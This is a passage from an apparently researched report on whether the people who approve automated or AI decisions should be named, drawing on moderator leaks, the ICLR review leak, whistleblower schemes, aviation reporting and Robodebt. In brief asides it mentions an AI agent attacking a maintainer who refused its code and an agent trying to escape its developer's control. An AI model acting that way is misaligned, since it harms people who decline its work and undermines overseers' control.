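Most of what happened to the driver would have happened even if newspapers had not named her. Uber knew who she was, the police met her at the scene, and prosecutors could have charged her without any publicity. The criminal charge would have made her name public in 2020, after the NTSB had described Uber's failures. But newspapers identified her earlier, so people learned her name and her old conviction before they knew that the car had detected the pedestrian and failed to brake.

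Naming the driver early mainly brought her the insults, the encounter with the stranger in the restaurant, and the trouble finding work. It had no clear safety benefit. The changes Uber made when it resumed testing didn't require the public to know her name. Uber put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

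Publicity did have some benefits. Readers learned far more about Uber's decisions from Wired's long account, which drew on interviews with the driver, than from the early coverage. But a reporter can interview someone without printing their name.

None of the experiments above appears to have varied whether participants knew the name of the person they were judging. Researchers could test the effect of a name by giving everyone the same account of a crash and identifying the driver by job title to some, by name to others, and by name and an irrelevant old conviction to the rest. They should ask how much participants blame the company as well as the driver, because a name could make participants blame the driver more or make them forget about everyone else.

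## Content moderators and reviewers whose names were exposed

The Tempe driver's name reached the press within days, but people whose posts are removed from a social network almost never learn who removed them. Moderators sometimes deal with dangerous people, and platforms keep moderators' names from users. Software faults have exposed the names of a group of moderators and, on another occasion, a group of scientific reviewers, all of whom had expected to stay anonymous. The aftermath of these two exposures is some of the best evidence on what people do with a name once they have it.

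### How software and people divide the work

A large platform receives far more posts than its staff could read, so most of the work happens roughly like this:

1. Software compares each new post with known banned images and estimates how likely it is to break the platform's rules.
2. If the software is confident enough, it removes the post without asking anyone.
3. Doubtful posts go to a moderator, along with many of those that users have reported.
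4. The moderator removes the post, leaves it up, or restricts it, for example by adding a label.
5. If the user appeals, another moderator or another program looks at the post again.

A moderator who confirms a flag is an approver, but nobody approves the posts that the software removes by itself.

Safety is the most obvious reason to hide moderators' names, but anonymity also keeps users from blaming individual moderators, often low-paid contractors, for rules they can't change. The secrecy suits the platform too, because a user who doesn't know who made a decision may not know whether any person made it.

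### Reasons and appeals instead of names

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions but not to name the moderator. A platform that removes a post must tell the user who posted it which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used software to find the post or make the decision, and how to challenge the result. If another user reported the post, the platform must identify that person only where strictly necessary.

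All platforms except those run by small companies must let users complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, so software can't settle them alone. A user who is still unhappy can go to court or to a certified independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. The largest platforms must also publish how many moderators they have for each EU language, those moderators' qualifications, and how often their automated systems make mistakes.

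These rules provide much of what a name would. The user gets an explanation and an appeal, and outsiders can see whether a platform has too few people who read Hungarian. But outsiders can't tell from the published figures that one moderator is careless, so the employer has to find that out from its own log. The user also can't look up the moderator's record, whereas the Colorado surgeon could look up the record of the insurer's reviewer.

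The rules work only if the reasons given are real and somebody reads the complaint. Requiring reasons isn't enough, since Cigna's denial letters also gave them. "Supervision" could mean that a qualified person reads each complaint, or that one person oversees software that processes thousands of them. A regulator could find out which is happening through random inspections like those suggested earlier.

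### The Facebook leak

In 2016, Facebook's moderators worked through their personal accounts. When a moderator banned a group's administrator, a bug showed the moderator's profile in a notification to the group's remaining administrators, according to The Outline's *A Facebook bug exposed content moderator profiles to terrorists*. Some of those groups had suspected links to Islamic State, Hezbollah or the Kurdistan Workers' Party.

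The fault exposed more than 1,000 workers in 22 departments and lasted about a month before Facebook fixed it that November, as Jenkins (2017) reports in *Facebook Accidentally Leaked the Identities of Its Content Moderators to Suspected Terrorists*. The moderators realised something was wrong when they received friend requests from people they were investigating, according to Engadget (2017).

About 40 of the workers belonged to a counter-terrorism unit in Dublin. Facebook concluded that suspected terrorists had probably viewed the profiles of six of them. One of the six, an Iraqi-born Irish citizen, left his job and hid in Eastern Europe. "It was getting too dangerous to stay in Dublin," he told The Guardian, which revealed the leak in June 2017. He came back when his money ran out, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook ‘Bug’ Automatically Leaked Moderators’ Identities to Suspected Terrorists*.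 By then he was unemployed and taking antidepressants, and he sought compensation from Facebook and the contractor that had paid him $15 an hour.

Facebook offered the six workers home alarms, transport to work and extra counselling. It also said it had no evidence that anyone affected had received threats, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook bug may have exposed moderators to extremists* (2017). That is somewhat reassuring, but someone planning to attack a moderator would have little reason to warn them. The man who fled lost his job and his home in Dublin because of what might happen, and he was reasonable to take the danger seriously.

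Six people out of more than 1,000 is a small share, but nearly all of the danger fell on the few who dealt with terrorism. An employer that looked only at the average risk could easily conclude that its moderators needed no special protection.

Facebook didn't need to expose the moderators' names. It needed a record of which employee had banned whom, but an employee number would have been enough. Gizmodo reports that the company began testing "anonymous" administrator profiles. In this report's terms, those profiles were probably confidential, since Facebook would presumably still know who had used them. We can't learn from the leak whether naming moderators makes them more careful, because they didn't know that anyone could see their names.

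On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write Community Notes under aliases that the public can't link to their ordinary accounts. These short notes correct or add context to other people's posts. Volunteers can lose the right to write notes if other people repeatedly rate theirs as unhelpful. Since July 2025 AI systems have been able to propose notes too, but a note appears only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. No volunteer decides alone, so nobody can easily be blamed or threatened for approving a note. The process is also slow, so it would be poorly suited to removing a terrorist video.

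### The ICLR leak

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest AI research conferences. Its reviewers score each submitted paper, the authors reply, and the reviewers may then change their scores. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, weighs all this and recommends whether to accept the paper. The public can read the reviews on the OpenReview website, but only the organisers and the area chairs are supposed to know who wrote them.

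On the morning of 27 November 2025, somebody told the organisers of the ICLR conference that a fault in OpenReview was revealing names. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. An hour after that, according to ICLR's account, the organisers learned that a dataset covering more than 10,000 papers, about 45% of the conference, was already circulating. By the next morning, someone had posted comments under 600 papers identifying their reviewers.

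The organisers heard of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that third parties had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The fault had existed for about three weeks, since the discussion between authors and reviewers began, and some reports suggested that people had exploited it from 11 November. The organisers had no good way to tell whether a reviewer who raised a score during those weeks had found the authors' reply convincing or had given in to pressure.

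They therefore stopped the discussion and restored every review and score to what it had been before the discussion. They also moved each paper to a new area chair, so that anyone with the leaked data would no longer know whom to pressure. Starting again with new reviewers would have been cleaner but would have meant replacing some 76,000 reviews. The new area chairs had to read the old discussion and work out where it would probably have led.

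This penalised some authors who had done nothing wrong. If a reviewer had honestly raised a score from 4 to 6 after the authors ran another experiment, the official score went back to 4, and the authors had to hope that the new area chair would notice why the reviewer had raised it.

In a retrospective, ICLR reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and took this as a sign that the repair had worked. The similarity is good evidence that the new area chairs were not unusually harsh or lenient overall, but it can't show that they chose the right papers, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected papers could cancel each other out.

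The fault also affected other conferences that use OpenReview, though less severely. At ACL Rolling Review, a review service for research on language and computing, the leak exposed the names of the chairs handling nine papers. The organisers replaced those chairs, although they had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names, according to *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025). They also promised new reviewers for any resubmitted paper whose earlier reviewers had been identifiable. Otherwise, a researcher who resents a review may meet the same reviewer again months later.

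NeurIPS, another large AI conference, threatened in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* to ban anyone who harassed a reviewer and refer them to their institution. ICLR banned the person who had spread the names, and rejected the papers of members it found had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment. But many of the cases came from outside the research community, and a conference has little power over people who don't want to attend it.

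### Had anonymity protected careless reviewers?

Some researchers thought the reviewers deserved to be exposed. Complaints about ICLR's reviews had been growing for weeks, and Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about a fifth of them were written entirely by AI. Eight days before the leak, ICLR (2025) had reminded reviewers that they must disclose any use of a language model and are responsible for what it writes. A reviewer who submits an AI-written review is in a similar position to someone who approves an AI system's finding.

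*Another vivid example of “in the worst case, what (tf) would happen*, a blog post by aritang, describes people who called the leak "karma". Their example was a reviewer who had listed 40 weaknesses and 40 questions for every paper, and who quickly raised a score after the leak identified him. If the story is true, being named changed what he did, but it didn't necessarily make his review better. He may have realised that his objections were unfair, or he may have wanted the authors to leave him alone.

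The leak also exposed careful reviewers. One had reportedly given the lowest possible score to a nonsensical paper that two other reviewers had praised. That reviewer deserved credit but also had the most to fear from the paper's authors.

Authors have the strongest motive to find out who reviewed a paper, and they nearly always want it accepted. Hardly anyone tracks down a reviewer to complain that a bad paper was accepted. Telling authors the reviewer's name therefore makes rejection riskier but does little to discourage careless acceptance. The software maintainer whom an AI agent attacked for refusing its code faced the same risk. In the randomised trials of signed review described earlier, naming reviewers made little difference to quality, but those reviewers knew about the arrangement in advance and nobody was offering them bribes.

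The critics had a better argument against the organisers, who already knew every reviewer's name and could have acted on it. ICLR took some action, running two AI detectors on all the reviews and telling area chairs which ones both had classed as entirely AI-written. The area chairs could disagree, since the detectors make mistakes and a reviewer might use AI to polish sound judgments. ICLR removes reviewers from the pool if area chairs repeatedly flag them for poor work, but it doesn't publish their names.

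This is probably a better remedy than a leak, though it has gaps. An AI detector can't determine whether a criticism is correct. Area chairs are busy volunteers, and a reviewer dropped by one conference may review for another whose organizers don't know about it.

Hiding names may also become harder. *ECHO* (2026) examines whether someone could identify reviewers from public text alone. Many reviewers submit their own papers to the same conference and write public replies to criticism. If software can match an unsigned review to one of those papers, the reviewer is probably one of its few authors. To test such matching, the researchers built a dataset from 11 journals that publish signed reviews, so they could check the matches against the reviewers' names.

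The same risk applies to any employer that publishes approvers' reasons but withholds their names. Reasons in the approver's own words are more informative than standard wording, but easier to match to a person. For sensitive decisions, an employer could have a second person rewrite the reasons before publication and keep the originals for a regulator.

### The harassment of Twitter's safety chief

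People in power sometimes expose a moderator's name deliberately. In May 2020, Twitter attached a fact-check to a post by President Trump about voting by mail. A White House adviser then named Twitter's head of site integrity on television, and Trump attacked him online. Twitter replied that no single person was responsible for its enforcement decisions. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that he was the one accountable and asked critics to "leave our employees out of this".

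The same employee later ran the company's trust and safety department, and resigned in November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. The next month Musk let selected journalists publish internal messages about past moderation decisions, many of which included employees' names. He also posted an extract from the former safety chief's doctoral thesis and falsely suggested that it argued for letting children use adult services. The man then received threats and had to leave his home.

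He was a senior executive who spoke publicly about Twitter's policies, so it was reasonable to ask him to explain them. The public also learned something about how Twitter had made controversial decisions from the internal messages. The thesis didn't help explain those decisions, just as the Tempe driver's old conviction didn't explain why the car hit a pedestrian.

Dorsey's approach in 2020 was sensible. As the person with the most power over the rules, he answered for them in public and tried to keep the staff out of it. But this protected the staff only while the company's leaders wanted to protect them, and two years later a new owner with different priorities had the same records. An employer that promises its approvers confidentiality should consider what a future owner could do with the approval log, and perhaps delete names once the period for appeals and investigations has passed.

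### Visa bans for work in moderation

In May 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions for foreign officials it considered responsible for censoring Americans. It widened the policy that December. A cable told consular officers to examine applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. Officers were to check CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking, and trust and safety, and to try to rule anyone who had done such work ineligible. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out this history in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

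The same month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the United States, none of whom moderated posts for a platform. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under EU law. The other four led organisations that study disinformation or help victims of online abuse.

The government says it is defending Americans' free speech. A State Department spokesperson told reporters that the country needn't admit people who "subvert our laws and deny our citizens their constitutional rights", according to Republic World (2026). The concern is reasonable, because an official who pressures a platform to remove posts can affect people who never learn about it and cannot appeal. But the December instructions could also cover a moderator who applied a company's rules against child abuse images.

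Hiding a moderator's name from users doesn't protect the moderator from this policy, because a consular officer can act on an applicant's job title without knowing which posts they removed. Even a moderator whose decisions were all confidential may have listed the job on LinkedIn when looking for other work.

A coalition of technology researchers sued in March 2026 and submitted evidence of a chilling effect. Members who were not US citizens refused to put their names on its annual report. Several asked the coalition to remove them from its website, and many stopped signing in at events. One, identified in court papers only as Member A, gave up most public advocacy. The government dismissed this as anxiety, but the evidence is more concrete than British officials' predictions in the asylum housing case because these members had already changed their behavior. However, it comes from one side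 of a lawsuit, doesn't include a count of everyone affected, and concerns researchers more than moderators.

In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, because it probably violates the First Amendment by punishing one side of a debate. The suspension isn't limited to the coalition's members, but he did not rule on any individual's visa. He left open what the government may do about foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. He refused to bar the government from using information in the lawsuit to act against the coalition's members, reasoning that the suspension had already reduced that danger.

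The two sides then disagreed about how much of the policy the suspension covered. On 4 November the court agreed with the coalition that the suspension covers a disputed paragraph, according to the list of filings in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a Knight First Amendment Institute page by the coalition's lawyers. The policy could still return if the government eventually wins. A foreign moderator deciding what to put on a CV has to plan for that, since an employment history is hard to hide later.

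### The Oversight Board's unnamed panels

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board that can overrule its moderation decisions. The board has about twenty members, including former judges, politicians, journalists and academics, and publishes all their names. A panel of five hears each case, with at least one member from the region the post concerns. A majority of the whole board must approve the panel's draft decision. The board then publishes its reasons, often with the views of a dissenting minority, but doesn't reveal who sat on the panel or how anyone voted.

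One of the board's earliest decisions concerned an Instagram post from Brazil that showed the symptoms of breast cancer. Software had removed the post because it contained nipples, although Meta's rules allowed them for this purpose. The board criticised the lack of human review and recommended that Meta tell users when software has removed their posts and let them appeal to a person. Readers could judge that reasoning without knowing which five members had written it.

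With twenty members and panels of five, a member picked at random has a one in four chance of having heard the case. The regional seat makes guessing easier. If the board has only two members from a region, at least one must have sat on any case from there, so each is at least 50% likely to have heard it. They may also be the members most at risk if the case involves a violent government or armed group at home.

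Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, but because votes are secret, it can't tell from a published decision which members ruled against it. A government can't easily punish a citizen on the board for a particular vote either, though it could still punish them for being a member.

But outsiders can't see whether a member sat on a case despite a conflict of interest, or whether one member always sides with Meta. The EU's Court of Justice names the judges who heard each case, so the parties can object to a judge with a conflict, but it keeps their votes secret. The Oversight Board could do the same and withhold names only where there is a real threat. In those cases, it could give the names to an independent auditor to check for conflicts.

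## Whistleblowers and people who report their own errors

People who report wrongdoing at work, or their own mistakes, often need their names hidden for much the same reason that the Oversight Board keeps its votes secret. Supporters of unnamed approvers can cite these reporting systems as a precedent, but how well it applies depends on how the systems work and whether approvers are in a comparable position.

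### Anonymous tips and confidential reports

Suppose a bank clerk believes a colleague approves an AI system's loan refusals without reading them. The clerk could send the regulator an unsigned letter, but if it leaves out the branch, the dates and how the clerk knows, an investigator has nobody to ask and may have to drop the matter.

The clerk could instead give the regulator their name in confidence. The investigator can then ask the clerk for details, but the clerk has to trust the regulator to protect the name. Even a careful investigator can reveal who the clerk is by asking the bank about something that only two employees knew.

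A two-way anonymous channel avoids part of this trade-off. The clerk files the report through a secure website and receives login details for an inbox. The investigator leaves questions there, and the clerk answers them without giving a name. The inbox works like a pseudonym, because the investigator knows the same person wrote every message. The channel doesn't help if the clerk never logs in again, or if the uploaded documents show who had access to them.

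People don't always choose anonymity when they can. In 2007 figures from the Security Executive Council, an industry group for corporate security managers, people who reported fraud and corruption stayed anonymous 36% of the time. But an anonymous channel may attract some people who would otherwise have given their names. In one experiment, participants were less likely to say they would use a named channel when an anonymous one was available.

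Employers sometimes judge named and anonymous reports by how often an investigation confirms them, which can be misleading. Suppose an employer receives 100 of each, and 60 of each are true. If investigators can confirm 80% of the true named reports, but only 50% of the true anonymous ones because they can't question the person, they will confirm 48 named reports and 30 anonymous ones. The anonymous reporters would look less honest, although they were equally truthful. If a two-way channel let investigators confirm 70% of the true anonymous reports, they would confirm 42.

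Investigators may also take anonymous reports less seriously, but the best-known experiment on this was retracted by its journal in 2015. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, by the accounting researchers James Hunton and Jacob Rose, reported that 83 experienced members of company audit committees found an allegation less credible when it was anonymous and put fewer resources into investigating it. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton had generated the data and provided nothing to support it, and his former university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. Rose, who had asked for the retraction, was not accused of fabricating anything.

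The paper's conclusion could still be true. Rains found in 2007 that members of online groups considered anonymous contributors less credible, but an online discussion is very different from a fraud investigation, so this is weak evidence about how audit committees behave.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

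The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted pilots to report such near misses. But it can also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. Controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can report too.
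2. NASA's analysts read the report and can contact the pilot with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot as a receipt, and keeps no copy.
4. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report.
5. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and publishes selected reports in a searchable database.

The pilot's name is therefore confidential at first, and the pilot becomes anonymous once NASA returns the strip. This lets investigators ask questions without leaving a name on file that somebody could later leak or demand.

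The receipt matters if the FAA learns about the mistake in some other way, such as from radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
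- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

AIN's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007) explains that each crew member has to file separately because only the person named on the strip can use the receipt.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA may not use any other report as evidence against anyone.

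A small calculation shows why the FAA waives the penalty instead of just reducing it. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 20% chance that the FAA will discover a mistake, and rates the harm of a suspension at 10. The expected harm of staying silent is 2. The harm of confessing to the FAA is 10 with no protection and 5 if the penalty is halved. A pilot who cared only about the penalty would confess for a halved penalty only if the chance of discovery were above 50%, so the FAA would mostly hear about mistakes it was likely to find anyway. Under the actual scheme, a report to NASA doesn't make discovery more likely and removes the penalty if the FAA discovers the mistake, so reporting is better than silence however small the chance of discovery.

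NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued over 8,150 alerts since the system began. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't measure how often pilots make mistakes, because reporting is voluntary.

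Most reports now reach NASA through airlines. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 application to continue collecting the reports, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports, including about 107,000 forwarded from airlines' own reporting systems. Many pilots therefore seem willing to report to an employer as well as to NASA. NASA predicts a significant loss of safety data if the protections end, which seems likely, although nobody has tested this by removing them.

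### A nurse who reported a fatal error

In 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had to give a patient a sedative called Versed before a scan. She typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet. When it didn't dispense the sedative, she overrode the system and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the bottle cap. She gave the patient the drug and left her alone, and the patient died.

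The nurse promptly reported the error, as the hospital required, and lost her job eight days later, according to Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. The hospital, by contrast, at first failed to notify regulators as the rules required, and it told the medical examiner that the patient had died of natural causes, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale*. It also reached a settlement that bars the patient's family from discussing her death publicly.

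According to *The Call to Decriminalize Medication Errors*, an anonymous tip in 2018 prompted a federal investigation, and prosecutors charged the nurse after the investigators reported their findings. The tip exposed an error that the hospital had failed to disclose, but the nurse who went to court had disclosed it. Whoever sent the tip may not have intended this. An anonymous whistleblower has little control over what the authorities do with the information.

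In March 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation and allowed her to have the charges removed from her record if she completed it, according to the American Hospital Association (2022). The state nursing board had already revoked her licence, though it took no action until the case became criminal. An appeals court has since upheld the revocation, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

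The prosecutors argued reasonably that this was more than a slip. They said she had made "a series of decisions" to ignore her training, according to Reporting Texas (2022). Her defence was that the hospital's new records system was causing widespread problems, and other nurses testified that they could use overrides to get around delays. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before the death, according to ICD10monitor's *Should Medical Personnel Self-Report Medical Errors?*. An investigator for the prosecution agreed that the hospital was partly responsible.

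The aviation system would not have protected the licence of a pilot in her position, because it excludes accidents, and NASA would have forwarded a report of a death with the name attached. The near misses that come before a death are a more useful comparison. If nurses elsewhere had taken the wrong drug from a cabinet after typing two letters and noticed in time, an independent body that collected their reports could have warned every hospital.

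The two largest cabinet makers have since updated their machines so that a nurse must type more than two letters to see a list of drugs. Many hospitals now check the barcode on a patient's wristband wherever staff give medication. The trial helped by making public the details that the hospital's settlement had kept the family from discussing. An official account of the error that left out the nurse's name could have done the same.

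### Did nurses become less willing to report errors?

Begley (2022), the hospital association's chief nursing officer, predicted after the verdict that it would discourage staff from coming forward. Barber (2022), in *Why a nurse's recent homicide conviction could make America's hospitals even less safe*, raised the same concern. These predictions are plausible, but there is little evidence that reporting fell.

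Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought the publicity might affect whether nurses reported errors promptly. Some had faced discipline, or threats of it, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. By the same calculation the pilot makes, these nurses had a strong incentive not to report, because their mistakes were unlikely to be discovered and they had no waiver.

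The nurses also said they had become more cautious. One said she would be more careful about overriding anything. Others had stopped accepting spoken orders from doctors and waited for written ones, even if this delayed treatment. That caution may prevent some errors, but it could harm a patient who needs a drug immediately. One nurse had left a job over unsafe staffing, and said that nurses who refuse an unsafe workload risk being accused of abandoning their patients.

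Eight volunteers from one hospital can't show how common these reactions are. The researchers recruited them through posters and personal contacts, so nurses who were upset about the case may have been more likely to take part. The nurses described what they feared or expected, and nobody checked whether they filed fewer reports.

Larger studies show that fear affects whether people report errors, but they can't isolate the effect of the conviction. AONL's *Nurses fearing retaliation don't report medication errors, near misses* describes a review of 42 studies, dating back to 1990, in which the main influence on whether nurses reported medication errors was how they expected managers, colleagues and patients to react. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* reports that only 64% of the 284,036 hospital staff surveyed in 2024 said leaders treated staff fairly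 after mistakes. Without a comparable figure from before the verdict, the survey can't show whether the verdict made things worse.

Counting error reports before and after March 2022 would not settle the question either, because the number could fall if nurses made fewer mistakes. Researchers would do better to look for errors in a random sample of patients' records from both periods and check what share staff had reported.

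In 2024, Kentucky's legislature unanimously passed a law that gives healthcare workers immunity from criminal charges over mistakes at work, with exceptions for deliberate harm. Workers don't have to report a mistake to get the immunity, whereas a pilot who wants the FAA's waiver has to report within ten days. The Kentucky law may reduce fear, but it gives nurses no extra reason to come forward.

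### Reporting channels at AI companies

In November 2025 the EU opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act, its main law on AI. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes the channel, which belongs to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI. It is for people with a professional connection to the companies the office supervises, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

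Everyone else has to use a separate complaints form and provide their name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. This makes some sense because an employee who reports their employer has more to lose than an outsider does. But approvers could have trouble reporting to the AI Office, which mainly supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The tool also covers organisations that use AI systems under the office's direct supervision, according to the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka. A hospital may fall outside that group, so an employee who approves an AI system's findings there may need to go to a national authority instead.

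Anonymity doesn't protect someone whose employer works out who they are. When the European Commission opened its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, it warned that people who broke a confidentiality agreement to report a breach had no legal protection against retaliation. EU whistleblower law would start protecting them on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Anonymity was therefore most of the protection available for roughly the first eight months.

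California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, puts more of the duty on companies. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and must update the person who reported every month, according to the text on FindLaw. The channel therefore has to work in both directions, so that the company can update someone it can't identify. The developer must also send its officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report, but gives senior people a chance to guess who wrote it.

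An employee can use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger. To be protected when they report to the authorities, they need "reasonable cause", so an honest belief may not be enough. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning a threat to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. An approver who sees an agent trying to escape its developer's control could probably meet that test, but one whose employer allows three seconds to review each benefits claim could not. That approver would have to rely on older laws, which generally protect people who report something illegal.

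Whoever receives a report also has to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that California's attorney general will need staff who can test whether a model has evaded its developer's control. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert. A two-way channel is especially useful for technical reports because investigators may not know what to ask until they have studied the first documents.

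US federal law had no equivalent by August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. The paper describes a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The paper also describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accuses her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

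Disputes over retaliation are hard to resolve because the employer can nearly always offer another reason for its actions. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but can make it harder to prove, because an employee who reported in secret may struggle to show that the managers who dismissed them knew about the report.

### When an approver needs the same protection

A whistleblower gives information to someone else, who investigates and decides what to do. If the information is wrong, the investigation should reveal this before anyone is penalized, and the investigator can usually check the claim against documents without publishing the whistleblower's name. An approver, by contrast, makes a decision that takes effect. The man in Kentucky went to jail because somebody acted on a face recognition match, and he had a much stronger claim to know who that person was than a company has to know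 who reported it.

The difference in power between whistleblowers and approvers isn't always clear. Whistleblowers have some power, because a false allegation can damage someone's career before an investigation clears them. Many approvers have very little, such as moderators who apply rules they can't change. An approver's lack of power is a reason to hold their managers accountable as well, but it doesn't by itself justify hiding who made the decision.

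Approvers need the same protection as whistleblowers when they refuse an AI system's proposed action, object to how fast they have to work, or report that they approved something by mistake. In each case, their employer may want to punish them for doing what the approval step is meant to do.

Anonymity does little to protect an approver who refuses an action, because the manager who wanted it can usually find out who stopped it. That approver needs a rule against retaliation and someone outside the team to enforce it. But the rule shouldn't remove every downside of refusing. In the earlier model, a publicly named approver refused anything with a risk above 10%. If protection cut the approver's loss from a needless refusal from 1 to 0.1, that threshold would fall to about 1%, and the approver would refuse almost everything. An employer could avoid this by banning punishment for refusals but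 still asking approvers to explain them, provided it also asks them to explain approvals.

An anonymous channel works much better for complaints about the pace of reviews. The insurance doctor who objected to her employer's targets used her own name, but dozens of colleagues could see the same dashboard, and any of them could have sent it to a regulator. The report would not have identified any one of them as the sender, and the regulator could have checked it against the company's records of how long each review took.

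Mistaken approvals are the hardest of the three to report anonymously. Often only the approver knows about the mistake, and the employer's log connects the action to their name. Even if NASA's method removed the name from a report that an agent had deleted a customer's records on a Tuesday afternoon, the employer could look up who approved the deletion. The FAA's ban on using reports as evidence would therefore help approvers more than removing their names.

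The other aviation conditions would need some changes. Ten days is far too long to wait for a report if an agent has just sent money to the wrong account, so an employer might waive the penalty only for people who report as soon as they notice. The employer would also need to tell anyone harmed by the mistake, because a person who is in jail or has lost a benefit can't wait for an anonymised summary. The approver could keep their job, and their name could stay out of the newspapers, while the person they harmed would still get an explanation and a way to appeal.

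Such a waiver should probably not cover someone who never looked at what they approved. The FAA excludes deliberate violations, and knowingly skipping every review is closer to a deliberate violation than to an honest mistake. But if the employer's targets left no time for review, punishing an approver who admits skipping it would discourage others from reporting the targets.

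## Public officials and the laws on recording and disclosing names

Some senior Australian officials hid their mistakes in Robodebt, an automated debt scheme that ran unlawfully from 2015 to 2019. Several inquiries have since had to decide which of the officials involved to name, and they reached different decisions.

### How Robodebt worked

Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and those who earned less received larger payments. The tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

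Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software spreads the student's $13,000 pay evenly over the year, as $500 in each of the 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (both figures are invented), the student appears to have been overpaid by $200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $2,600 in total. A 10% penalty brings the debt to $2,860, although the student owes nothing.

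Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records only gave staff a reason to look at the file. A compliance officer read it, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken the same staff 43 years.

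The scheme therefore made recipients do the checking. They had to go online and explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, and if they didn't respond, the software raised a debt. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it shows what happens when an organisation removes the approver. In most cases nobody had to agree that a particular person owed money, so there was no individual officer to name. The scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The government took $11,500 from one Melbourne mother's bank account overnight, although she had agreed to a payment plan.

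### Who approved the scheme
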